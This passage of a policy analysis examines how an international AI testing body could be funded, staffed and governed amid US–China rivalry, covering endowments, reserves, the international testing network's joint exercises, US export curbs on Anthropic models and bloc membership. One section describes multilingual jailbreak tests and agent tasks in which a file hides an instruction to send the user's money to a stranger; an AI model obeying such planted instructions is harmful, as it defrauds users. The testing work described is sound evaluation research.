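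Averaging the endowment's value over three years protects the trust's spending from sudden market falls. The endowment shrank from $366 million in 2020 to $277 million in 2022, but the trust withdrew about $11 million in 2022, the most in any year from 2015 to 2024, according to an external review (Crop Trust, 2025). The benefits arrive slowly. According to the same review, the endowment paid for 10% of the trust's grants to genebanks in 2015 and 54% in 2024. The trust wants $625 million by 2030, enough to provide $25 million a year, but the reviewers expect this target to be difficult to reach.

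An endowment's main advantage is that donors cannot take their gifts back. Crop Trust (2026) lists $83.2 million from Germany and $81.5 million from the United States, and that money will keep earning returns whatever either government decides next. New gifts are much less reliable. Donors added $37.7 million in 2024 but only $57,000 in 2025. The total rose by about $5 million in the first half of 2026, but the increase came from profits the trust had made by investing a cheap loan from a German state bank.

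At a 4% annual payout, an AI testing body that needed $60 million a year would require an endowment of $1.5 billion. Raising that much would take more than a century if donors gave at the average pace of the Crop Trust's donors. If governments split the $1.5 billion according to the UN's scale of assessments, the United States would pay $330 million and China $300 million. The American share would be four times what the country has given to the Crop Trust's endowment, and China is not on the trust's list of endowment donors.

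A permanent fund may also be the wrong choice for such a fast-changing field. If the cost of testing rose 5% a year faster than other prices, $60 million would buy only as much after ten years as $37 million does today. A fund meant to last ten years would be much cheaper. It would need about $490 million to pay out $60 million a year, if it earned 4% after inflation. This would give the laboratory time to show that it is useful, although its staff would begin looking for other jobs well before the money ran out.

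The investments could themselves create a conflict of interest. The Crop Trust measures its returns partly against a global share index, and large technology companies make up a big part of such indexes. A testing body with a similar portfolio would lose money whenever its findings hurt those companies' share prices. To avoid this, it would have to exclude AI developers and their main suppliers, and would miss some of the gains if the AI industry did well. It should also hold its assets in several countries so that no single government could freeze them all.

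An endowment would also reduce members' control somewhat. Governments that pay dues can cut the budget of a laboratory that has become careless or outdated, but they have little control over one funded by its own investments. The founding agreement would need to give them another remedy, such as the power to replace the director after an independent review.

### How large a reserve a testing body would need

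A reserve can keep a laboratory open while it waits for late payments. International bodies often hold one as a working-capital fund, which they draw on when cash is short and refill when the payments arrive. Dividing the reserve by average monthly spending gives the number of months it covers.

The UN began 2026 with no cash reserves, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026). A reserve covering one month of its regular budget would have required about $288 million. China's unpaid dues in July equaled a month and a half of spending. The old rule on returning unspent money could also come back, because the General Assembly changed it only for a four-year trial, according to The Straits Times' *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments* (2026).

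An AI body that charged dues on the UN's scale would need the following reserves to survive a full year without payment from its largest members.

| Members that do not pay | Share of the budget | Months of spending | Reserve for a £66 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 20% | 2.4 | £13.2 million |
| United States | 22% | 2.6 | £14.5 million |
| Both | 42% | 5.0 | £27.7 million |

The climate secretariat's reserve of about one month would therefore be far too small. Alliance Bioversity International – CIAT, an agricultural research organisation, has more protection, with $38 million in reserve at the end of 2025, enough for about 86 days, according to its *Finances*. But it spent $188 million that year against revenue of $177 million, and covering a gap of that size every year would use up the reserve in about three and a half years. A reserve can cover a delay in payment but not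 the permanent loss of a member's contributions.

Reserves also help in emergencies. The oil fund planned to hold £19 million in working capital in 2026. Its general fund pays up to about £4.1 million towards each spill, so it could begin compensating the victims of four large spills before collecting another levy. A testing body might need money just as quickly if a developer released a dangerous model without warning.

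Holding a reserve does little to reduce the laboratory's independence, but the money set aside cannot be spent on tests. Building up £27.7 million would use five months of the laboratory's budget, and members might vote to take it back in a difficult year. A large reserve also makes late payment easier to excuse, because the laboratory stays open. One solution would be for each member to deposit six months of its dues on joining, about £7.3 million for the United States and £330 for the smallest members. The laboratory would draw on a late payer's deposit first, and would suspend that member's access to shared computers if the member did not refill the deposit within a year.

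## Sharing testers, computing power and access to models

A testing body needs testing methods, secret test questions, computers, skilled people and access to the models. Its members may refuse to sell it some of these at any price. They could share all five, but some are riskier to share than others, and some would be easier for one member to cut off.

| Resource | What a member gives | What a rival could learn | How a member could cut it off | Whether others could replace it |
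|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Procedures, scoring rules, software | Which dangers the member looks for | Stop sharing new versions | Yes, and they keep the old versions |
| Test material | Secret questions and simulated targets | What the member fears, and sometimes how to cause the harm | Withhold new questions | Yes, with time and scarce experts |
| Computing power | Machines, or time on them | What guests run, if the rival owns the machines | Close accounts or refuse chip exports | Partly, by renting elsewhere |
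| People | Specialists on loan | The skills and gaps of other members | Recall them or refuse visas | Slowly |
| Model access | Permission to test, ideally before release | The model's abilities and weak points | Order or ask the developer to stop | No, unless the developer has published the model |

### The Network's joint tests

A member that publishes a testing method can still use it, and the others keep their copies if that member leaves. The Network started by sharing methods and has published three joint testing exercises, held between November 2024 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each of the ten members did in these exercises.

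In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability to answer from a supplied text without inventing things, and its performance in several languages. Small differences in how the institutes set up a test could change the same model's score.

The second exercise tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes gave two downloadable models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and jailbreaking (tricking a model into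 ignoring its safety rules), according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the AI model that graded the answers sometimes disagreed with human reviewers. A shared laboratory would want to use AI graders because they are cheap, but the results would be less reliable for members whose languages the grader handles badly.

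The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). For fraud and leaks, the testers gave two unnamed models simulated tools and tasks in English and eight other languages. In some tasks, the agent had to read a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it ignored the instruction and did the job, but failed if it refused the whole task. Two other models graded the results, and people then checked them.

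Seah and colleagues treat the models' scores as secondary because the exercise was meant to improve testing methods. France and South Korea ran their own variations of the fraud and leak tests. In the cybersecurity part, the testers separately analysed the effects of different prompts and of bugs in the virtual machines (the simulated computers on which the agents worked). Either a different prompt or a bug could lead two competent laboratories to disagree about the same model.

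The members' roles were unequal. Kenya wrote 10 of the 158 tasks on fraud and leaks, while Singapore ran the main tests. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. They found no record of Kenya running one, but do not conclude that it couldn't have. A member that only writes questions has to trust others to report the answers, and may be unable to continue if they leave.

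The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the second, reported in full in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), or in the third. It hosted the Network's San Diego meeting in December 2025, which led to a consensus statement on automated evaluations the following February. The members agreed that evaluators should define their aims before testing, estimate the uncertainty in their results and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They did not agree on how much evaluators should disclose about dangerous abilities or how flexible a standard report form should be.

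The American account of the same consensus is more political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) includes practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" among the aims of American participation. According to AISI, the guidance that the Network completed around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul builds on NIST's guidelines. The United States has therefore kept its influence over the methods despite missing two of the exercises. Chinese laboratories can use the published guidance, but the Chinese government would probably hesitate to endorse methods that the United States promotes in these terms.

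### Keeping test questions secret

Other laboratories cannot fully repeat a test without seeing its questions. The Network largely avoided this problem in its third exercise because 148 of the 158 fraud and leak tasks came from public collections. A body that tested whether models help users make biological weapons could not rely on public tasks in this way.

A leaked test question can help a model score well from memory. It can also make the model look safer than it is, because the model may learn to refuse that exact request while still answering similar ones.

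The risk of a leak grows with the number of laboratories that hold the questions. Suppose each of ten members has a 3% chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. If each member held a different tenth of the questions, a leak would be just as likely, but it would usually spoil only a tenth of the collection. If a model then suddenly did much better on one member's questions than on the rest, the body would also have a good idea of which member had leaked them.

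Members could also keep their questions to themselves and exchange only scores. To prevent cheating, each could publish a cryptographic hash of its question file before the test. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one word of the file produces a different code. After the test, the member would show the file to a few inspectors from other countries, who would compute the code again. A matching code would prove that nobody had changed the questions after seeing the results, but not that the questions were good. The inspectors would also see the questions, so a member that did not trust the inspectors would have to write new ones.

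When testers use a closed model over the internet, its developer can record their questions. Chinese testers examining an American model this way would show an American developer, and perhaps its government, what they were worried about. The developer could promise not to keep records, or it could install the model on isolated machines in a third country. Few developers would agree to the second arrangement, because they would fear that somebody might copy the model.

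### How governments close access to models

Access to closed models is the hardest resource to replace, because only the developer can provide it. The US government showed on 12 June 2026 that it could quickly take this access away, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models. These were Fable 5, released to the public three days earlier, and Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected organisations.

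The letter required Anthropic to get a licence, approved case by case, before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not quickly tell which users were American, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the government to be worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the flaw minor and the response disproportionate.

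Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models. The letter relied on a 2018 export control law, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department often sends private letters restricting sales of chip technology to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

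The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls cover goods, software and technical information that cross a border, whereas Anthropic's models stay in the United States and foreigners use them through the cloud. But Anthropic complied within hours, so these doubts did not help anyone who lost access. A testing body could lose access because of an order that a court might later find unlawful.

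The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, and included foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that, in return, the company agreed to work with the government on the release of both models and future ones.

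The order also affected foreign government testers, although Britain's AISI had already done part of its work by testing both models before their release. Britain asked Washington for an exemption from the ban and was refused (Stan, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, 2026). On 16 June, a British minister told the House of Lords that the models were unavailable worldwide, and did not suggest that AISI had kept its access (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

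Accounts of the EU's position differ. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* relayed a Bloomberg report that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access after the order. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June and that the EU lost the offer within days. ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September.

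In September the White House reportedly restricted British testing without a formal order. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, whose director later wrote that nobody outside the United States had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House then asked both companies to withhold their next models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. At around the same time, AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

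The White House restored Britain's access to new AI models for safety tests after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. In October Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

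Letting American testers go first is reasonable in some respects, because each additional laboratory is another place from which a model's weaknesses could leak, and the American authorities may want dangerous flaws fixed before foreigners learn of them. But if a government reviews a model until its release date, everyone else can test it only once the public has it. The United States also gives up useful help from foreign testers. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

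A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee could exempt named testers from export controls and let them finish any test they had begun. The United States could still break the guarantee, but breaking a promise to an ally is harder than sending a company a letter. China would be much less likely to get such a guarantee, since the June order was aimed partly at Chinese military intelligence.

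### What open-weight models change

Testers do not need a government's permission to examine an open-weight model. Its developer has published the weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model, and no government can take back copies already downloaded. Testers can also study the model's inner workings, alter it and ask it secret questions without revealing them to the developer.

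American testers can already examine many leading Chinese models without Beijing's help, because the models are open-weight. For example, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. Chinese testers cannot examine the best American models in the same way, as these are closed. Washington therefore has little reason to trade access to American models for access to Chinese ones.

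That could change if China closed its models too. Outlook Business reports that Beijing has been considering restrictions on overseas access to some advanced models, but does not specify which ones or whether foreign testers would be exempt. Such limits would make testing harder at first, but they would also give Beijing something to trade. The two governments might then agree to give each other access to one closed model.

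Open-weight models are a poor substitute for early access. Testers get them at the same time as criminals, and if a test finds a serious danger, nobody can recall the model. The most capable models are also usually closed. The Chinese company Moonshot AI called Kimi K3 the world's largest open-source model when it unveiled it in July 2026, but acknowledged that it trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. Running a model that large also takes expensive computers, which many members do not have.

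Open-weight models would be a good place for rivals to start. An American and a Chinese laboratory could each run the same public test on one open-weight model from each country and compare their scores. Neither would have to reveal any secrets, and they would find out whether they could agree on a result before trying anything more sensitive.

### Computing power, people and the ITER precedent

Members that depend on borrowed computers cannot be sure of finishing a test. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects, asking who designed each one and who controlled the computers, data, funding and model access it relied on. They found that evaluators who controlled the design but not these resources never had more than partial independence. They counted free computing credits from a company as only partial control, because the company can withdraw them.

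Richer countries have the same problem further up the supply chain. Narayan told a parliamentary committee in July that a country without access to Nvidia chips is "not truly sovereign", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). One of his first tasks as minister was to negotiate for 100,000 advanced chips to be placed in Britain. He also wants to buy from several suppliers and eventually make some chips at home. A testing body could negotiate for chips and buy from several suppliers, but it could not make its own.

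Lending testers carries different risks. Testers on loan learn how colleagues from other countries work and take that knowledge home. Their home government can also recall them at any time, perhaps in the middle of a test. The June order revealed a further problem, because it applied by nationality as well as location. In an international laboratory on American soil, the American staff could legally have kept using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while their foreign colleagues would each have needed a licence.

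ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is the best-known case of rivals contributing equipment instead of cash. The EU bears about 45% of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States about 9% each. About 90% of their contributions are in kind, mainly components that each member's own companies build. Governments like this arrangement because it spends their money at home and gives their companies experience with difficult technology. But the parts have to fit together, and one missing part can delay the whole machine.

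Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested this weakness. Russia's share included one of the six large ring-shaped magnets that hold the hot fuel in place. Russia stayed in the project and shipped the nine-metre-wide magnet from St Petersburg that November. The magnet reached the site in early 2023. If Russia had kept it, the other members would have had to order a new one and wait years for it. They might have been able to order it from a Chinese institute that Europe had already commissioned to make a different ring magnet.

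Under the ITER Agreement of 2006, a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost. This discourages members from leaving, but the debt doesn't supply the parts engineers are waiting for, such as magnets. Russia's continued participation is encouraging, though it may have stayed partly because it wanted the results, which members share.

Computing power is easier to replace than a fusion magnet, because one suitable machine can often do another's work. A testing body could therefore ask its members for more computing time than it needs. If three members each promised half of the required time, any one could leave without stopping the tests. The spare capacity would cost little if its owners could use it until the testing body needed it.

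However, ITER is better protected in one respect than a testing body would be. Russia cannot easily take back a magnet once it is in France, whereas a member that lends computing time can withdraw it within minutes. A testing body would be more secure if members gave it machines outright, although it would still need spare parts and software updates. ITER's members also lose few sales by sharing what they learn, because fusion power is still a long way from the market, whereas AI companies already earn money from their models.

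### Which safety work rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines whether working together in each area of research could advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that shared protocols and research on verification may be suitable for cooperation.

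A protocol is an agreed procedure, such as how to isolate a dangerous model during a test or what to report after an accident. If a Chinese laboratory learned how to stop an agent from escaping onto the internet, Americans would be safer too. The US plan to share testing methods with China, which Bessent announced in November, also mostly concerns protocols.

Verification means checking another party's claim without relying on trust in that party. For example, a developer might claim that the model it sells is the one the testers examined. Researchers could work together, using a harmless model, to look for a way to confirm this without seeing the weights. Each country could then inspect any resulting tool for hidden weaknesses before using it.

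Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to share, because the elicitation techniques that bring out a model's full abilities could also make it a better product or a better weapon. A simulated power company network helps testers measure how well a model can attack such networks, but it could also help a military train a model to attack them. Rivals could still compare how they calculate uncertainty or check for grading errors without sharing their elicitation techniques or simulated networks.

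Safety research is hard to separate from commercial progress. A method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably prevents accidents, but it also makes the agent easier to sell and more useful to an army. This is a good reason to examine each joint project separately, but a weak one for refusing them all, because companies already publish many such methods and a project that uses only published work gives a rival little extra help.

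Security officials may worry more about exposing their experts than about sharing research. Regular meetings let intelligence services identify experts, learn what they are working on and try to recruit them. Governments can reduce this risk by holding meetings in a third country and keeping the participants away from sensitive projects at home. But those restrictions may exclude the people who know most about advanced models.

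Critics could also say that the safe areas are too modest, since two governments might spend years agreeing on definitions while their companies release increasingly dangerous models. Neither government would learn from shared protocols what the other's newest model can do. But the protocols would make a later exchange of results more useful, because each side would know how the other had obtained its results.

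### What the test-ban monitors share

The organisation set up under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shares data and analysis as well as methods. It has a network of more than 300 stations and laboratories around the world for detecting nuclear explosions. The stations detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive material. They send their measurements to a data centre in Vienna, which shares the measurements and its own analysis with the states that have signed the treaty. The 187 signatories include the United States, China, Russia, Israel and Iran.

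The treaty has not entered into force because some of the states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its monitoring system nevertheless detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The data centre gives each state the measurements but does not accuse anyone of breaking the treaty. States can have their own scientists interpret the data, so a government that distrusts the staff in Vienna does not have to accept their word.

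Members host the stations and can interrupt the data they send. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site on the White Sea, several Russian stations that measure radioactive particles stopped transmitting. A senior Russian official said that sending the data was voluntary. Stations in other countries kept working, but the Russian readings were missing just when other governments most wanted them.

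An AI testing body would have fewer alternatives than a nuclear test monitoring body if a member stopped cooperating. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, so they can detect it without the cooperation of the government responsible. A model running in a data centre gives off no comparable signal, so foreign testers need access to it. More laboratories abroad would not help them examine a closed model that its developer or government refused to share.

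Test-ban data stays useful after 187 states have seen it, because records of past earthquakes don't make a future explosion easier to hide. But publishing a secret AI test can make it unreliable for every later model that trains on it. The records of a test can be as dangerous as the questions, because they may contain a model's working instructions for an attack.

A testing body could send every member the scores, the methods, the margin of error and any urgent warning, but keep the current questions and full records in a secure room. Testers from at least two rival members could read them there and report whether the evidence supported the published result. Once a test became too easy for newer models, the body could publish any questions that would not help an attacker, so that members whose testers had not been in the room could check its earlier work.

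## Joining, leaving and belonging to two camps

A body that lets only its members' testers into a secure room must first decide who can become a member. Its membership rules also affect its income, since they determine how soon a departing government can stop paying. The hardest question in 2026 has been whether a member may also belong to a rival group. The United States has told its partners that they should not, but Kazakhstan has so far stayed in both the American and the Chinese groups.

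### How states join

The least restrictive rule is open accession, under which any state can join by accepting the treaty. The UN climate convention has this rule, and nearly every country has joined. Open accession brings in as many paying members as possible and avoids arguments about who deserves a seat. But it would oblige a testing body to admit governments that it did not trust with test questions about biological weapons.

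China was almost as relaxed when it recruited WAICO's founders. According to Fudan University, six of the eight countries that signed the agreement at the end of July did so through their diplomats in China, without sending a minister.

The United States is more selective and treats Pax Silica as a group for trusted partners. Pax Silica had 25 signatories after Italy joined in July, while the Network still has its ten original members. A leading country that controls invitations can keep out governments it distrusts, but outsiders will then see the body as that country's project.

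Existing members can also vote on each candidate. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, admits a new member only if all the others agree. If a testing body with twelve members had this rule, and each member had a 5% chance of objecting to a candidate, independently of the others, the body would turn away 46% of candidates. With American and Chinese members the figure would probably be higher, because each would have a reason to block the other's friends. If admission required only a two-thirds majority, a single rival could not block a candidate. The body could then handle the security risk separately, by inspecting a candidate's laboratory before sending it any secret questions.

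Observers attend meetings but do not vote, and they usually pay no dues. Canada, Estonia and Taiwan are observers in Pax Silica, according to Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026). Taiwan makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state. Observer status lets it take part without settling the dispute over its statehood. A testing body could offer the same status to the United States or China if either hesitated to join. Either might remain an observer permanently, since it would get the body's methods and warnings without paying dues.

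### How states leave

Most treaties let a member leave if it gives notice, but the required wait varies, as the rules of four organisations show.

| Organisation | How a state joins | When its exit takes effect | What it owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency | By right if it is a UN member, otherwise by vote | 31 December of the year after notice | Dues up to that date |
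| UN climate convention | By accepting the treaty | One year after notice | Dues up to that date |
| CERN | By unanimous vote | End of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice | Dues up to that date |
| IAEA | By vote, after its board recommends the state | On notice | Dues for the whole year |

A notice period gives the body time to find other money, and sometimes gives the departing country time to reverse its decision. In July 2020 the first Trump administration gave the World Health Organization a year's notice that the United States would withdraw. Joe Biden became president the following January and cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect. The American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement took effect in November 2020, but the country rejoined 107 days later because the agreement made returning easy.

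Collecting final dues from a departing member is hard. When the United States joined the World Health Organization in 1948, Congress made paying the current year's dues a condition of leaving, but the second Trump administration withdrew the country in January 2026 without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025. An AI testing body that held a deposit from each member could at least keep the deposit of a member that left without paying.

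A long notice period carries more risk in AI testing than in health or climate, because a member that had decided to leave would have a year or more to copy secret questions and learn the weaknesses of other countries' models. The body could end access to sensitive material on the day the member gave notice and still charge it dues until the exit took effect. The departing government would complain that it was paying for nothing, and might stop paying. Even so, losing a year's dues would usually do less damage than losing tests that took years to build.

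Members can also suspend or expel a state. Taking away a state's vote because it is behind on its dues is a mild form of suspension. Expulsion is rare, and the UN has never expelled a member, partly because any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto it.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, suspended Russia's voting rights in its parliamentary assembly in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Russia, which supplied about 7% of the budget, stopped paying in 2017, and the assembly restored its rights in 2019. When Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, the other members expelled it within three weeks and covered the missing money themselves. A member that pays a large share of the budget can therefore make its suspension expensive, but this does not always protect it from expulsion.

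In a testing body, a bloc with a majority might expel its rival on a pretext. The founding agreement could limit the grounds to serious offences such as leaking secret questions or trying to steal a model. It could also require votes from both camps, but then a guilty member's allies could protect it. Cutting off a member's access to secret material would be easier to agree on, because the member would keep its seat and its vote.

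### The American draft letter of August 2026

On 14 August 2026, Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, a declaration of shared aims signed at the June summit in Washington. Some of the signatories also belonged to Pax Silica. According to Outlook India, the department wrote in the draft that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

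The draft did not name China or WAICO. It described joining Pax Silica as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*). The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether the wording would change. The department declined to discuss leaked documents.

Kazakhstan prompted the letter. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed Pax Silica's declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement in Washington on 25 June, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Exactly three weeks later, he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

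A US official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision for AI. Pax Silica's members are supposed to screen investments and protect sensitive technology, and Washington wants them to coordinate their export controls. A country that bought advanced American chips and let Chinese companies into the same data centres could weaken the controls the group exists to support.

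China's embassy in Washington urged the United States to stop making countries take sides and not to politicise trade and technology, saying such pressure would hold back AI everywhere and serve nobody's interests. When the Pax Silica countries signed a further declaration in November, the Chinese foreign ministry again objected to closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Beijing has its own reasons to favour openness. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that China has to win over third countries to build a coalition, while Washington already has a strong network of allies.

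The two memberships do not clearly conflict on paper. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) notes that Kazakhstan's published summary of the WAICO agreement does not mention sharing data, computing or controlled technology. A conflict could still arise once WAICO starts work, for example if it set security standards that Pax Silica rejected.

The risk also depends on what a country contributes. In January, before WAICO existed, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, distinguished between minerals and chip manufacturing when asked about countries close to China. Kazakhstan's main strengths are minerals and energy, so by that reasoning Washington could tolerate its membership of both groups while keeping it out of the most sensitive projects.

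### What Kazakhstan did

Kazakhstan left neither group. Azattyq Asia reported that Washington had still not sent the letter by 7 September, and there is no public sign that it has done so since. American officials made the same point in other ways. In late August Paul Kapur, the State Department official responsible for the region, reportedly told the Kazakh government in Astana that he was worried that the country belonged to two mutually exclusive initiatives. Neither side published the Kazakh reply.

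President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev gave a partial answer soon afterwards, in an interview with China's state news agency. He said that Kazakhstan's views on fair access to technology agreed with China's, and called WAICO a significant step towards an open system of international coordination. American investment nevertheless continued. On 2 October two Kazakh telecoms companies signed an initial agreement with the local arm of Firebird, an American developer, to build a data centre, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. On 22 October RUSI still counted Kazakhstan as the only signatory of Pax Silica that also belonged to WAICO.

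The State Department had already said publicly in October that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision, as quoted in Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. The word "substantively" leaves room for a compromise. Kazakhstan could keep its WAICO membership but do little there, or delay accepting the agreement under its own law.

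On 15 November the United States and nine other Pax Silica countries signed a new declaration in San Francisco without Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan's absence may not have been a punishment, since 15 of Pax Silica's 25 signatories were missing and the event was a retreat for founders. But the ten also plan working groups on subjects such as supply chains and the security of AI systems, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). If the real benefits of Pax Silica come from these groups, Washington can withhold them from a country by not inviting it, without having to expel it from Pax Silica.

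Kazakhstan has been able to resist partly because both sides want something from it. It supplied 28% of the uranium that American civilian reactor operators received in 2025. It also borders China, which is one of its main trading partners. Local officials say Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in Kazakhstan that year. The political scientist Zamir Karazhanov expects American pressure to fail, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026).

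But Kazakhstan is also vulnerable. Both of its national supercomputers run on American chips, and it had to wait for an American export licence to start the first. Its planned data centre complex would need 100,000 more American chips. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, calls the country's situation "very precarious". A country with no uranium to sell would find it even harder to refuse.

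### Other countries with a foot in both camps

Kenya belongs to the Network and very probably to WAICO, although no official list confirms the second membership. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, names only a few of the founders, and Kenya is not one of them. Kenya does appear in a full list published by the car website Supercar Blondie in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. The newsletter AI Central also names Kenya in *China Plants The Flag*.

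There is some reason to trust the unofficial list, because it has ten African and twelve Asian countries, the same numbers as in the Reuters report that The Straits Times published as *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) lists Egypt and Qatar as signatories, but neither is on the unofficial list. The article is probably wrong about Qatar, which is in Pax Silica and would therefore have been a second country belonging to both groups.

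Kenya's case differs somewhat from Kazakhstan's because the draft letter concerned Pax Silica, and the Network has no treaty that could forbid a second membership. But the American institute describes countering authoritarian influence as one of its aims in the Network, so it might object if Kenyan testers took on a large role in WAICO.

Singapore could become the most difficult case for the United States. It helped to found Pax Silica, signed the November declaration and led several of the Network's tests, but it says it is also considering joining WAICO. The United States could leave Kazakhstan out of chip projects without much loss, but if it excluded Singapore, it would lose one of its most capable testing partners.

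Overlapping memberships are already common in bodies that handle little secret information. For example, Brazil and Serbia are founders of WAICO and also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a policy forum that includes the United States.

A testing body that banned dual membership would lose income and contacts. In the invented example, each smaller state pays $5 million towards a $120 million budget. If four of them had to leave because they also belonged to the rival group, the body would lose a sixth of its income. It would also lose the members best placed to explain each camp's methods to the other.

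The body could allow members to join a second group but regulate how they behave. A country in both groups could use separate teams and promise not to pass secret questions or test records between them. Washington would reply that nobody can see what colleagues tell each other in private. Giving each member different questions would help trace a leaked question, but not a conversation about how a test works. Countries in both groups might therefore have to accept less access to secret material than other members.

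### How often governments leave, and whether others follow

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations. The list included the UN climate convention, the IPCC and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their computer security. It did not include the IAEA or WIPO, whose patent system many American companies use. The US therefore seems more willing to stay in bodies that benefit it directly, although it pays the IAEA late.

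The order did not end all 66 memberships at once. Treaties with a notice period still applied. Many of the UN bodies are offices that a state cannot leave separately, so the United States could only stop attending their meetings and paying for their work.

*Hello, Goodbye* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2019) counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945, or roughly three a year. The January order covered about a third as many exits as all governments together had made in those seven decades. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the American list includes UN offices and informal forums that the study would not count as separate organisations.

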